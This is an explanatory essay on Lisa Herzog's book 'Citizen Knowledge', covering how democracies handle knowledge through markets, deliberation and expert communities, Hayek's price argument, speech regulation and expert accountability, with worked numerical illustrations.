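# Lisa Herzog's "Citizen Knowledge": markets, experts and what democracies need in order to know

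## What does "Citizen Knowledge" argue?

*Citizen Knowledge* (2024), by Lisa Herzog, examines how democracies with capitalist economies deal with knowledge. It is a work of political epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how knowledge and political institutions affect each other. Herzog argues that in recent decades these societies have left too much of their knowledge to markets, which has exposed them to manipulation by the most powerful players, often corporations. She wants them to strengthen their epistemic infrastructure, her term for the institutions and practices that create, check and correct knowledge and pass it to decision-makers (p. 7). Her examples include schools, the news media and rules for online content.

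Herzog has a degree in economics from Munich, teaches political philosophy at the University of Groningen and became dean of its philosophy faculty in January 2023, according to The Loop, a political science blog. Oxford University Press published the book in open access on 24 August 2023, according to the University of Groningen's *New book release Lisa Herzog*, though the copyright page is dated 2024. In December 2024 the journal Œconomia devoted a symposium to the book, which Cyril Hédoin (2024) opened with *Introduction to the Symposium on Lisa Herzog's Citizen Knowledge*. That month Pierre-Yves Néron (2024) also reviewed the book for the Society for Business Ethics in *Citizen Knowledge*.

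One of the cases behind the book is the tobacco industry's long fight against medical research, which Herzog retells from the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway (pp. 2–3). Evidence that smoking causes lung cancer had begun to accumulate by the 1940s. The companies found and paid the few scientists who doubted it, counted on journalists to report both sides, and delayed regulation for decades. Herzog is interested in the industry's choice to attack the knowledge on which a policy would rest, which can work better than attacking the policy itself.

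### Knowledge as something people share

English-speaking philosophers long treated knowledge as something a single mind possesses. On this view, someone knows that the cat is on the mat if she believes it, the belief is true and she has good grounds for it. Herzog thinks this account leaves out that people act and talk to each other (p. 27). People learn most of what they know from others, including their own date of birth.

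Herzog follows philosophers who explain the concept of knowledge by what people use it for. Edward Craig argues that people need a word for knowledge to pick out good informants, meaning those others can rely on. Bernard Williams adds that finding things out takes effort and that someone who has made the effort may gain by keeping quiet, so everyone has a reason to use shared knowledge without adding to it. Sharing therefore depends on norms of accuracy and sincerity, and in many settings also on formal rules and third-party checks (pp. 29–32).

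Truth is still more than a matter of agreement, since Herzog insists that false beliefs come into conflict with reality, though this can take a long time. Someone who gets the bus timetable wrong finds out when no bus comes, but daily experience does not correct someone who believes that Bill Gates released the coronavirus. Many claims that matter in politics are about as far from daily experience as that one (pp. 33–34). When experience does not correct a belief, other people have to, and they need institutions in which to do it.

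Knowledge in Herzog's sense is also practical, because it lets people act and can give them a duty to act. An employee who learns that a colleague has misallocated public funds, for example, may have to report it, and may wish she had never found out (p. 39). People can therefore have motives for not knowing. Psychologists have described how people seek out agreeable sources and avoid evidence that threatens their income or their group, and Herzog concludes that giving people information may not be enough for them to acquire knowledge (pp. 40–41). She is careful with this literature, since some studies that seemed to show facts "backfiring" on those who hear them have failed to replicate.

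If people know things as members of groups, injustice between groups will affect their knowledge too. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls wronging people as knowers "epistemic injustice" and distinguishes two forms (pp. 45–46). In testimonial injustice, a hearer gives a speaker too little credence because of a prejudice about who she is, as when men dismissed women's testimony as irrational. In hermeneutical injustice, a group lacks the concepts to understand or convey its own experience. Before feminists coined the term "sexual harassment", women who suffered it had trouble saying what was wrong. Herzog adds that class can have the same effects as gender and race, though philosophers have written less about it. These injustices harm society as well as the person wronged, because people can't use evidence to correct their mistakes if nobody believes it or can put it into words.

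### Markets, deliberation and expert communities

Herzog distinguishes three mechanisms a large society uses to deal with knowledge. They are ideal types in Max Weber's sense, pure patterns that real institutions only approximate (p. 52). Each suits some kinds of knowledge better than others, and each can decay until it looks the same but no longer works.

Markets deal with knowledge about what buyers prefer and can pay for, and what sellers can supply at what cost (pp. 57–58). This knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and prices make it unnecessary to collect it. If people lose their taste for apples, growers have to cut the price, and next season some of them offer pears. Nobody needs to know why tastes changed, and the economist Friedrich Hayek built the best-known defence of markets on this point. Participants also have a reason to act on what they know, since they gain or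 lose money by it. This works only if sellers compete and cannot manipulate buyers' preferences or the rules. Even then, people's wants count only if they can pay to satisfy them (p. 60).

Deliberation is the exchange of reasons among citizens or their representatives before a collective decision. Herzog argues that it can in principle take in any kind of knowledge, because it has no fixed method (p. 64). People can weigh an engineer's calculation against a tenant's experience, and both against a claim about fairness. They can also find out that they have been asking the wrong question. Even a story or a street protest can contribute, if made in good faith. The conditions are demanding, since all relevant perspectives must get a hearing, rank must carry no weight, and participants must want to get things right. Someone who only pretends to want to get things right can exploit the openness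 of the others, and Herzog concedes that this pretence is very hard to spot (p. 69).

The evidence on whether real people meet these conditions is mixed. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has documented how groups go wrong. Members dwell on what they all know already, go along with the crowd, and may end up more extreme than they began. Herzog contrasts this with the experiments of the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues, who bring randomly chosen citizens together with moderators and balanced information. Their 2019 event, America in One Room, involved 526 registered voters in the United States. The participants moved closer together on many policy questions, including some about immigration, and came away with a better opinion of people on the other side (p. 67). This is good evidence that citizens can deliberate when the setting is well organized. It is much weaker evidence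 about how people talk at work or online, and Herzog grants that those who dislike deliberation very likely decline such invitations.

Expert communities deal with specialised knowledge, which most people lack. Such a community trains its members and checks their claims by shared standards. Like the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, Herzog takes experience as the main mark of expertise, so she counts sheep farmers in Cumbria as experts. Government scientists were slow to appreciate the farmers' knowledge after the Chernobyl accident (p. 75). To exclude astrologers, she also asks that a community seek continuity with established science and show some success by its own methods. Experts depend on trust as much as laypeople do. A physics paper may have dozens of authors, none of whom can check all the others' work, so trust among experts rests partly on procedures, such as peer review,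 and partly on character (pp. 77–78). Expert work goes wrong when members chase status within their field, when funders' interests steer the results, or when people treat specialised findings as enough to settle a political question. This last problem is one reason why Herzog proposes a partnership in which experts and the public share responsibility.

Herzog deliberately leaves voting out of the scheme. A theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet seems to show that majorities are good at finding the right answer. If each voter has a better than even chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and they judge independently, the majority is right more often than a single voter. With an individual chance of 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648 among three voters, and about 0.98 among 101. Herzog doubts that elections satisfy the conditions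 (pp. 70–71). Parties bundle many issues, people vote from interest and identity as well as judgement, and the public discussion that informs voters also makes them less independent. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, a bigger electorate also makes the majority more likely to be wrong. She therefore treats voting as a way to make decisions and express citizens' equal standing, and thinks its quality depends on the deliberation before it.

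### An illustration: heating and the climate

Herzog uses climate change as an example throughout the book, but the following illustration is not hers. A parliament wants to cut emissions from home heating and has to choose between taxing gas and banning new gas boilers.

Expert communities work out how much warming a further tonne of carbon dioxide causes, how fast emissions would have to fall to stay below a given temperature, and whether heat pumps work in badly insulated houses. The experts include installers, who know such houses first-hand, as well as climatologists. These questions should not be decided by a vote. Herzog thinks news outlets were simply mistaken when, for years, they paired people who accept that humans cause climate change with people who reject it (pp. 119–120).

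Buying and selling reveals what each household would give up to keep its boiler, which experts cannot tell parliament. When a tax raises the price of gas, some owners switch from gas at once, others insulate the roof, and others pay the higher price, while installers expand where the orders come in. But the market doesn't reflect the wishes of a family that would like to switch and has no savings. The price of gas also doesn't reflect damage to the climate until someone decides that it should.

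Deliberation is needed for the remaining questions, such as how much risk the present generation may leave to its grandchildren and whether landlords or tenants should pay. These questions mix value and fact, and people in different situations know different parts of the answer. If the committee that prepares the law listens to landlords but dismisses tenants as people who do not understand money, it commits testimonial injustice. It probably also produces a worse law, because tenants know which costs landlords pass on. Prices cannot settle the final choice between a tax and a ban, because that is partly a choice about how far to use a market at all.

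### Institutions, truth and the primacy of politics

Herzog calls her approach democratic institutionalism. It takes democracy as given and asks which institutions, formal and informal, make it work. She thinks political philosophers since the 1970s have argued mostly about principles, such as what a just distribution would be, and have rarely spelled out the role of particular institutions (p. 124). She follows the economist Douglass North in defining institutions as the rules of the game in some area of life, written or unwritten. Press law is an institution in this sense, and so is a newsroom's habit of confirming a story with a second source. Institutions have to last to protect equal freedom and participation, but they must not threaten either. Separation of powers and accountability are old ways of preventing that (p. 126). People have duties to uphold institutions, both as citizens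 and in their jobs.

In this part of the book, Herzog mainly argues that democratic institutions need a notion of truth, "however modest and pragmatic" (p. 122). She applies it to the factual assumptions that enter a decision, but not necessarily to the outcome of a vote; one may prefer to call a budget, for example, reasonable or unreasonable. Citizens must be able to call out false assumptions (p. 41). Otherwise, each camp would have its own facts and its own methods for establishing them, and the two would have nothing to reason about together (pp. 7–8). Herzog adds that many dictatorships have tried to undermine their citizens' sense of a common ground of truth (p. 123).

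The argument about the two camps shows only that citizens need to agree on some facts, and people can agree on something false. The earlier point about reality explains why self-government needs accuracy as well as agreement. A society that agrees on a false account of its rivers or its diseases can deliberate smoothly and then fail to achieve what it decided. Herzog sees a dilemma without a general solution in who should certify the facts when knowledge is uncertain, because a lone dissenter may be a crank or may be ahead of her time (p. 35).

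Herzog also defends the epistemic primacy of politics in deciding which mechanism handles what. Democratic deliberation sets the frame for markets and expert communities, as she put it to the Blog of the APA in its *Recently Published Book Spotlight*. She gives two arguments (p. 84). The first, from the political theorists Jack Knight and James Johnson, is that democracy is reflexive. Its procedures let people ask whether an institution still works, change it, and then ask the same of the procedures themselves. A market has no procedure for asking whether there should be a market. The second argument, which is directly about knowledge, is that experts typically start from premises and methods they take as given, whereas people deliberating together can combine findings from several fields, question the assumptions behind them and ask whose voice is missing.

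Herzog holds that barriers between research and political struggle often give the best results, and that they take careful institutional design (p. 49). Politics should set these barriers and then mostly respect them, so a parliament should not vote on the findings of virologists. But whoever may change the barriers can also do so for bad reasons. A government that dislikes its climate scientists will describe an attack on them as democratic oversight. Herzog's standard suggests testing whether a change leaves researchers and citizens better able to detect errors, but such a government would not apply that test honestly.

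Samuel Ferey's comment in the Œconomia symposium, to which Herzog replied in *Response to Comments* (2024), is titled *Consumers, Citizens and Experts: Towards a Mixed Epistemic Constitution?* (2024). A mixed constitution, in the tradition that Montesquieu made famous, divides power among several bodies so that none rules alone. Herzog appeals to that tradition herself, and consumers, citizens and experts match her three mechanisms. But she gives one of them, deliberation, priority over the others, which a mixed constitution in the strict sense does not allow. A reader can reconcile the two ideas by reading her as giving deliberation priority only in deciding how to divide the tasks, while in day-to-day work no mechanism may take over the tasks of another.

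### The objection from voter ignorance

This is a lot to ask of citizens, and some critics think it is far too much. Surveys show that many voters cannot state basic facts about their own political system. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), and the political philosopher Jason Brennan, in *Against Democracy* (2016), attribute this to incentives as well as schooling. One vote almost never changes the result of an election, so voters gain almost nothing by studying the issues and lose almost nothing by indulging a prejudice. A shopper who chooses badly at least has to live with the purchase. If voters' errors were random, they would largely cancel out in a big electorate, but Caplan argues that they lean the same way, in which case Condorcet's arithmetic implies that the majority will probably be wrong. Caplan concludes that more decisions should be left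 to markets, while Brennan would leave more of them to knowledgeable people.

Brennan's later proposal, enlightened preference voting, is harder to dismiss than simply restricting who may vote. Everyone votes, takes a test of political knowledge and gives some demographic details. Statisticians then estimate what the same population would have chosen if it had been well informed, and that estimate decides the result.

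Herzog's first answer is that democracy does not need to be justified by its results. Caplan accused defenders of democracy of "democratic fundamentalism", and Herzog accepts the charge, at least at the level of norms (p. 9, note 36). But she is an experimentalist about particular institutions, open to different forms of participation and expert advice, and to different ways of choosing representatives.

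Her second answer is that the critics look at voters in isolation (p. 22). How well citizens hold politicians to account depends on the institutions around them and on how far money distorts what they hear. Low survey scores are therefore at least as much a reason to repair those institutions as to take power away from voters. In *Why democracies need epistemic infrastructures*, Herzog accordingly sets aside the dispute over whether epistemology supports or undermines the case for democracy, and asks what infrastructures democracies need to function well.

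The alternatives, experts and markets, also have problems. Experts cannot supply the values that a political decision requires. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, some governments seemed simply to follow the virologists, but they could do so because saving lives looked like the only aim that mattered. Once the effects of school closures became a concern, other values and other kinds of expertise mattered too (p. 83). Markets depend on rules that somebody has to make.

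Accepting Caplan's label will not persuade anyone who thinks that only good results can justify democracy, and for the justification itself Herzog refers to others, including Knight and Johnson (p. 8). Scholars disagree about whether epistocracy, the rule of the knowledgeable, can be defeated on epistemic grounds. Hédoin argued in 2021 that the epistemic critique of epistocracy is inadequate. Jeroen Van Bouwel has since argued in *Strengthening the epistemic case against epistocracy and for democracy* that such a critique can succeed, using research on the benefits of diverse groups and on what lay volunteers contribute to science.

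The point about values is also a stronger objection to government by experts than to Brennan's voting scheme, which aims to keep the public's values and correct only its information. A defender of Herzog could answer that facts and values are often too entangled to separate in this way (p. 64), and that whoever writes the scheme's knowledge test decides which facts matter. This seems largely right, but people who write school curricula also decide which facts matter.

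Better schools and media would presumably produce better-informed voters, but present voters would have to demand them, and each still has little to gain from studying politics. Herzog says her proposals for the internet are feasible only if citizens and politicians recognise the need for them (p. 12). A sceptic could also accept that institutions matter but doubt that their effect is large enough. Settling that would require comparing countries whose schools, broadcasters and unions differ in strength, and measuring how well voters in each judge the governments they have had.

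## Which kinds of knowledge can markets handle?

Herzog uses "free market thinking" to mean the belief that markets regulate themselves and process knowledge better than any other institution. She prefers it to "neoliberalism", which has become a polemical term (p. 87, note 3). The best argument for this belief comes from Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Herzog accepts much of that argument and objects mainly to how far others have extended it.

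### Hayek's argument

Hayek asked how a society can make good use of its resources when nobody knows all the relevant facts. He granted that a panel of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge. But much also depends on "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a machine standing idle, a ship sailing half-empty or a supplier failing to deliver. The people on the spot know these facts, which change daily. Nobody can send them to a planning office as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be decisive. Hayek therefore concluded that the people on the spot should decide, using prices to learn what they need to know about the rest of the economy.

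His example was tin, illustrated here with invented figures. Mines supply 100 tonnes a month at €20,000 a tonne. Electronics makers buy 40 tonnes and would pay up to €50,000 a tonne. Canners buy another 40 and would switch to aluminium above €30,000. Toymakers buy the last 20 and would switch to plastic above €24,000. Then a mine floods and supply falls to 80 tonnes. At the old price buyers still want 100, so they outbid each other until the price passes €24,000. The toymakers then switch to plastic and demand falls to 80 tonnes, without any user of tin needing to know about the mine.

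A planner might instead cut everyone's tin by a fifth. Society would then give up uses worth 8 × €50,000 + 8 × €30,000 + 4 × €24,000 = €736,000, compared with 20 × €24,000 = €480,000 in the market. To do as well as the market, the planner would have to know all three limits, and every firm would have a reason to exaggerate its own. The higher price also leads scrap dealers to recover more tin, and the toymakers' orders make plastic more expensive, so other users of plastic economise too. Hayek called this a "marvel", though he didn't think the adjustments were perfect, and he admitted that the system works less well when prices are rigid.

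"Worth" in this calculation means what buyers are able and willing to pay. Herzog adds that people who follow prices can act as if they knew what others know, without knowing it (p. 59). This saves effort, but sometimes the cause of a price rise matters. A manufacturer may want to know whether tin has become more expensive because of unrest in a producing country or because a competitor is buying it up. People learn from markets mainly when they buy often and see the results quickly, as they do with apples much more than with houses (p. 58). Markets handle expert knowledge worst, because experts usually have to explain what they know before others can use it.

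### How the argument became popular

Hayek's essay grew out of a dispute that began in 1920, when Ludwig von Mises argued that socialist planners, without market prices for machines and raw materials, could only guess how best to use them. Some socialists replied that planners could imitate a capital market by trial and error. Hayek and Mises thought no imitation could keep up with constant change.

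This argument became politically attractive during the Cold War because it tied prosperity to individual freedom. It also let defenders of free enterprise speak in the name of consumers, when they might otherwise have looked like lobbyists for companies (pp. 87–90). The Mont Pelerin Society, which Hayek founded in 1947, promoted the argument, as did think tanks and Milton and Rose Friedman's television series *Free to Choose*.

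Herzog thinks the qualifications didn't reach the public (pp. 93–95). In 1970, for example, the economist George Akerlof described how the market for used cars may break down when buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones. They offer less for any car, so owners of good cars stop selling. Economists knew this well, but the economist Dani Rodrik suggests that in public they felt obliged to defend markets against people who didn't understand them. Herzog says other changes and shifts of power, which she doesn't analyse, also contributed to the market reforms that followed (p. 95). Her history therefore makes it plausible that the argument about knowledge helped the reformers, but it doesn't establish how much.

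The reforms reached public institutions as new public management, which meant running them by methods borrowed from business. Officials judged hospitals by patient numbers and schools by average grades, and often ranked them. Herzog regards such indicators as imitation prices, since they reduce many different cases to one number that people are supposed to adapt to (pp. 97–98). But people can improve the number without doing the job better. The psychologist Donald Campbell described a police department whose superiors looked at the ratio of solved to reported cases. The police tried to keep reports down and concentrated on cases that were easy to solve (p. 99). Financial rewards can also crowd out the wish to do good work for its own sake, and competition for the best score gives colleagues a reason to keep their insights to themselves. In *Lisa Herzog's "Citizen Knowledge"* (2023), a blog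 post about page 99 of the book, she gives the example of scientists, who find it hard to take on fundamental problems if success means many publications.

This does not always happen. The anthropologist Johanna Mugler studied prosecutors in South Africa who constantly talked about improving "the stats" but still did careful work, because careful work earned them the respect of colleagues and managers (pp. 100–101). Herzog therefore wants to keep indicators as one tool among others, in institutions with a strong professional culture.

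A follower of Hayek could argue that the failures of new public management are evidence against imitating markets where there are none, but little evidence about real markets, such as the market for tin. A ministry's target is the kind of statistic Hayek distrusted, because it comes from the centre and lumps together cases that differ. A real price comes from people who trade with their own money and can go elsewhere.

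### Six questions about real markets

Herzog judges real markets by whether prices reflect relative costs and indicate, without systematic distortion, where goods and capital should go (p. 147). Defenders of markets should accept this standard. Herzog asks six questions about whether prices meet it.

The most basic question is whether a market suits the task (pp. 148–150). Patients want to be healthy, but they often can't tell which therapy will work, so it makes little sense to treat them as customers. Where a market does suit the task, it needs competition. Some economists think monopolies are harmless as long as rivals are free to enter. Herzog replies that rivals often can't enter freely, for example where entry takes a lot of capital or where a service becomes more useful the more people use it. Big firms can also buy up newcomers, and then a start-up may do best by posing just enough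 of a threat to get bought. She wants governments to decide case by case whether to use a market, and then to make sure that buyers have real alternatives and that newcomers can compete.

Defenders of markets say that markets satisfy people's preferences, but sellers also shape those preferences (pp. 150–156). If an advertisement creates a desire and the product then satisfies it, the buyer may be no better off than before. Herzog asks for conditions in which people can form their own preferences, including truthful advertising and the disclosure of facts that sellers would like to hide. She doesn't infer that officials know what people truly want. American law permits "puffery" in advertising, meaning boasts so exaggerated that supposedly nobody takes them literally, but the legal scholar David Hoffman has collected studies showing that some people do. Labels can tell shoppers about emissions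 or working conditions, but the political scientist Gordon Bullock found that the quality of the information varied widely across 245 eco-labels and company ratings. And few shoppers have time to research everything they buy.

Other institutions, the epistemic infrastructure of markets, therefore have to do much of the checking (pp. 156–160). Shoppers can choose food by price and taste because regulators have already dealt with hygiene and toxic ingredients. Hayek later accepted that certified information improves markets, though he doubted that only governments could provide it. Herzog, too, thinks independence matters more than who runs the institution. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies took fees from the companies whose financial products they rated, and they gave far too many high ratings. She wants checkers to be independent of those they check, and she wants new checkers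 for new products, such as digital services that collect their users' data.

Prices can also be wrong because part of the cost falls on outsiders (pp. 160–161). Herzog's main example is carbon dioxide. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a seat on a flight costs the airline €100 and sells for the same amount, and that each passenger's share of the emissions does €60 of damage to other people. Someone who values the trip at €120 will fly and gain €20, but other people lose €60, so society is €40 worse off. The standard remedy, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, is a tax equal to the damage, which raises the fare to €160. This traveller then stays at home, while someone who values the trip at €200 still flies, and the government doesn't need to know how much either of them values it. Herzog supports pricing carbon in this way, with measures to protect poorer households. The reform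 still relies on Hayek's mechanism, but with a corrected price.

Financial markets are a harder case (pp. 161–165). Journalists and politicians treat share prices as a forecast for the whole economy. This would be reasonable if prices incorporated all available information, as they do according to the efficient market hypothesis. But then nobody could profit from gathering information, so nobody would bring it into the market. Traders also try to guess what other traders will think, which John Maynard Keynes compared to a beauty contest where one has to predict who will get the most votes. As a result, prices can move far from the state of the underlying businesses, and there is no reliable way to tell when they have. Right before the 2008 crash, they seemed to show an economy in good shape. Herzog suggests a tax on financial transactions to slow speculation, and rules against conflicts of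 interest. She thinks these would probably help but doesn't claim they would be enough.

Finally, knowledge is hard to sell (pp. 59–60 and 165–169). Buyers can't judge its value before they have seen it, and afterwards they can refuse to pay. Patents address this by granting inventors a temporary monopoly in exchange for publishing what they have found. Stronger patents give a stronger incentive to invent, but the public then pays high prices for longer and other inventors have to wait. Herzog thinks the law now favours patent owners too much. Companies word their patents vaguely, use them to block competitors, or buy them only in order to sue, and one patent even covers a sealed crustless sandwich. She wants to shift the balance towards the public, most urgently for life-saving drugs, and mentions easier or compulsory licensing as one way. She notes that researchers still disagree about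 whether too much patenting has held back research.

### The marketplace of ideas

The metaphor of the marketplace of ideas applies free market thinking to speech, suggesting that truth wins if speech competes without regulation. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes introduced it into American law in a 1919 dissent, writing that the best test of truth is the power of a thought "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market". Later writers traced it to John Milton's attack on the licensing of books in 1644 and to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* of 1859. Herzog points out that Milton and Mill wrote about contests rather than trade, and that Milton explicitly denied that truth was a ware (p. 112).

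She finds that ideas differ from goods in several ways (pp. 107–112). People who pass on an idea still have it, unlike people who sell apples. Some beliefs are part of a person's identity, and that person will defend them against better alternatives. Many people want comfort or drama more than truth, and a market will supply what they want. A fruit market should cater to different tastes, but people argue about facts to arrive at something everyone can accept. If claims about vaccines were traded like fruit, each false claim could keep a loyal following.

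The metaphor also doesn't settle whether speech needs rules, since ordinary markets have many. In 1969 the US Supreme Court used it to justify regulating broadcasters. Herzog prefers a comparison with sport, where opponents want to win but respect the rules and accept defeat, and where different games have different rules (pp. 113–118). Courts and research institutions aim at truth, and they closely regulate who may speak when and how arguments must build on each other. In other settings it may be right to allow anonymity or rudeness. Companies have a weaker claim to free speech than people do because they lack people's political and expressive interests, so a state may regulate what drug companies say about their products. It may also require automated accounts to identify themselves as automated.

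Defenders of free speech will object that regulators also make mistakes, which are harder to correct if regulators can silence their critics. Herzog rejects censorship, and she bases free speech on autonomy, democracy and toleration, which are reasons to protect it even where it doesn't lead to truth (pp. 116–117). Much of what she proposes is "structural regulation", a term she takes from the philosopher Judith Lichtenberg. It includes limits on media ownership and support for public broadcasters, but doesn't restrict particular statements. She argues that the rule of law and the separation of powers keep the risk of censorship small (p. 118).

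That answer is reasonable for structural rules, but less convincing for another measure Herzog thinks may be legitimate, regulating professional climate change denial. An official would have to decide which claims are false and who counts as a professional. Climate science is about as clear a case as one could find, but a later government could use the same power in a much less clear case.

### Would politics do better?

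Regulators of ordinary markets also make mistakes, but Herzog replies that the existence of bad regulation doesn't show that markets would do best with none (p. 148, note 11). The flight example supports her up to a point. If the airline's costs are constant and the values travellers place on the trip are evenly spread, the loss to society is proportional to (h − t)², where h is the harm per passenger and t is the tax. With a harm of €60, a €30 tax removes three quarters of the loss. The tax does more damage than no tax only if it exceeds €120, twice the true harm. A regulator can therefore be badly wrong and still improve matters, provided it is trying to get the tax right.

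Economists of the public choice school, who study politicians and officials as people with interests of their own, doubt that proviso. Herzog has doubts too, because she expects companies to lobby hard for rules that would benefit them in every later transaction (p. 146). A libertarian could even count two of her examples as failures of government, since states grant patents, and the rating agencies mattered so much partly because legal rules allowed only highly rated assets for certain investments (p. 158). The libertarian philosopher Matt Zwolinski nonetheless wrote in the journal *Ethics* that Herzog had provided a "thoughtful, comprehensive, and fair-minded treatment" of neglected issues, though one can praise how she treats the debate without accepting her reforms.

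Herzog's own safeguard is publicly funded independent research, because if regulators learn about the health effects of a food from the company that sells it, the rules will probably favour that company (pp. 171–172). She also wants governments to rely less on gross domestic product. It adds up market transactions, so it rises when indebted households pay more to their banks, and it does not show who gains and who loses (pp. 172–173).

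Better information doesn't settle what to do with it. Baujard (2024) examines this problem in *Citizen Knowledge & the debate on information in welfare economics in perspective*, from the perspective of welfare economics, the study of how public decisions affect people's well-being. Such decisions draw on people's preferences and on knowledge, which can give a reason to revise those preferences. But this assumes that the knowledge is true, which Baujard thinks is open to debate. Decisions also depend on collective ethical norms, which are legitimate only if experts and citizens can debate them openly. She therefore asks, as a minimum, for transparency about which knowledge counts as relevant. In the flight example, the €60 includes a judgement about how much harm to future generations should count, and travellers who pay the tax could reasonably ask who made that judgement.

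Herzog offers an answer to much of this. She warns that governments cannot easily determine people's "true" preferences (p. 151), and she wants citizens' assemblies and more public attention for seemingly technical questions of market regulation (p. 174). But she keeps truth as a standard for factual claims, so for her, transparency would be necessary but not sufficient.

None of this shows that politics does better in a particular case, and Herzog says we have to compare actual institutions. Where democratic politics is incompetent or corrupt, a market may sometimes provide healthcare reasonably well, at least for those who can pay (p. 170). Defenders of markets would give vouchers to those who can't. Herzog considers it an empirical question whether vouchers would serve them better than a public health service, and the answer may differ between countries.

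## How should experts, including AI developers, answer to the public?

A patient with a voucher can choose between doctors but usually can't check what any of them says. Citizens are in the same position when they have to judge a policy on drug safety or nuclear power. They are political equals, but on any given question some know far more than the rest and can abuse that advantage. Herzog thinks this dependence on experts is unavoidable, since even a society that wanted to give up a technology would need experts to dismantle it (p. 177). Surveys show that trust in doctors and scientists varies between countries but has not declined overall, so she doubts that people have simply lost faith in experts. She suspects that resentment, where it is genuine, has more to do with corrupt practices than with expertise as such (pp. 177–178).

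The tobacco industry's campaign is her main example of such corruption. The companies paid the few scientists who doubted that smoking causes cancer, and courted famous scientists, including Nobel Prize winners from unrelated fields. Industry associations set up think tanks, sent thousands of booklets to doctors and accused their critics of "junk science" (p. 2). They insisted that there was "no proof", which was hard to rebut because researchers are supposed to question accepted results and rarely claim complete certainty. The industry only had to make the question look open, and opponents of climate policy later used the same method. Some of the scientists the tobacco industry paid sincerely doubted the link, so a rule against lying would not have stopped them.

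### Accountability and trustworthiness

Herzog thinks that controlling experts more closely has limits, even when nobody relies on crude indicators and the experts are willing to comply (pp. 186–188). Research involves many judgements that outsiders can't check one by one. A toxicologist who decides how much evidence to demand before calling a chemical harmful has to weigh false alarms against missed dangers, which is partly a question of values. Somebody would have to repeat the study to audit every such decision. The people competent to do that are mostly colleagues, and in a narrow field colleagues are often friends or rivals, or owe each other favours. Herzog quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who writes that "the tension between informed and independent judgement is real" (p. 188).

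People can also demand accountability in bad faith. In 2009, leakers released emails by climate researchers at the University of East Anglia and quoted them out of context to suggest that the researchers had manipulated data. The leakers claimed to be holding the researchers to account (p. 188).

Herzog therefore wants to combine accountability with trustworthiness. She borrows the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between trusting people and merely relying on them. Kant's neighbours could rely on his regular habits to tell the time, but he would not have betrayed them by sleeping in (p. 189). A doctor who recommends a needless operation for the fee betrays the patient. Trustworthy experts, in this sense, accept an obligation to the people who depend on them and have some motive for meeting it other than fear of getting caught. A sense of professional duty is enough, even if they aren't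 fond of their patients (pp. 189–190).

An example with invented figures shows why control and conscience may both be needed to deter research fraud. Suppose a researcher would gain €100,000 by falsifying a result, checks catch 5% of falsifications, and the penalty is €1 million. The expected penalty is €50,000, so someone who cares only about money will cheat. Someone who would also give up €60,000 to avoid the shame will not, because the two deterrents add up to €110,000. If stricter checks catch 7.5% of falsifications, the expected penalty rises to €75,000. But if researchers resent the suspicion and the value they put on avoiding shame falls to €20,000, the total drops to €95,000, which is less than the gain from cheating.

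Herzog argues, without using numbers, that controls strict enough to catch every abuse would cost too much and could undermine experts' willingness to do the right thing (p. 190). But conscience alone isn't enough in the example either, since shame valued at €60,000 doesn't outweigh a gain of €100,000. She therefore keeps formal rules, such as a duty to declare conflicts of interest, and legal sanctions for blatant abuse. O'Neill calls this combination "intelligent accountability" (p. 191).

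### What experts and the public owe each other

In the partnership model, expert communities and the democratic public share responsibility for how experts produce knowledge and how others use it. Herzog builds on the "democratic professionalism" of the political theorist Albert Dzur, who wants professionals to share tasks with laypeople instead of hoarding their knowledge (p. 183). She extends it beyond the traditional professions to others, such as nurses and Indigenous groups who know a local environment (p. 180). She would keep professional licences because they help outsiders see who is qualified (p. 193), though critics have long complained that doctors and lawyers use them to keep out competitors.

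Experts' first duty is to provide expertise. They have to train newcomers, keep up to date, review each other's work and expose fake journals and credentials (pp. 193–194). They should also protect colleagues with unpopular views, because a community finds its errors through criticism. Tobacco companies exploited this openness. Herzog calls the result an "almost unresolvable dilemma", since nobody can always know in advance whether a maverick is right (p. 195).

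Her remedies target funding more than dissent. She wants researchers to disclose their sponsors, and would ban academics from lending their names to papers that companies have produced. She also cites David Michaels, who has written about industry's influence on American science and proposes a scientific counterpart to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law that tightened company auditing (pp. 195–196). Such rules would have exposed much of the tobacco campaign. But a sincere doubter who openly declared their funding could still have testified, and journalists would still have had to explain how few of the doubter's colleagues agreed.

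The public, in turn, owes experts funding and some independence. Researchers who constantly compete for short-term grants have little time to replicate studies or talk to citizens, and they find it hard to refuse money from problematic sources (pp. 196–197). Citizens should help set research priorities but leave the findings to researchers. The philosopher John Dewey compared the public to a man who knows where his shoe pinches, and the expert to the shoemaker who knows how to mend it. Herzog thinks this separates ends from means too neatly. The best repair may cost more than the man wants to pay, or help now and cause trouble later, so he and the shoemaker have to keep talking (pp. 197–198).

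Much can go wrong when knowledge passes from specialists to politicians, journalists and citizens. Herzog calls handling this transfer the management of interfaces. Anyone who passes on a finding has to pass on its limits too. A sound policy experiment, for example, may reveal little about what would happen in another country. Publishing the documents is necessary but not enough, because most people need someone to explain them (p. 198). Experts should volunteer what they know about a danger, once they have checked it for errors, and say how uncertain they are. They should not claim authority outside their own field, as the tobacco industry's Nobel laureates did, or pose as neutral while pushing an agenda (pp. 199–203).

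Journalists should report how far experts agree, and find out whether they agree independently or because they share a funder (p. 203). Assemblies of randomly selected citizens can question experts and discuss what the experts should study. The philosopher Philip Kitcher suggests that such assemblies might also help control scientific expertise. Herzog is more doubtful, because the members might first have to learn a great deal about the field (p. 204, note 135).

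Experts and the public also have to work toward epistemic justice, so that prejudice doesn't decide whom people believe. Expert communities have often excluded people because of their sex or background, and the public has often trusted doctors too much and nurses too little (pp. 181–182). Some groups distrust experts for good reasons. In the Tuskegee study, for instance, American researchers withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. Experts have to understand such a history before they can expect these groups to trust them (p. 206).

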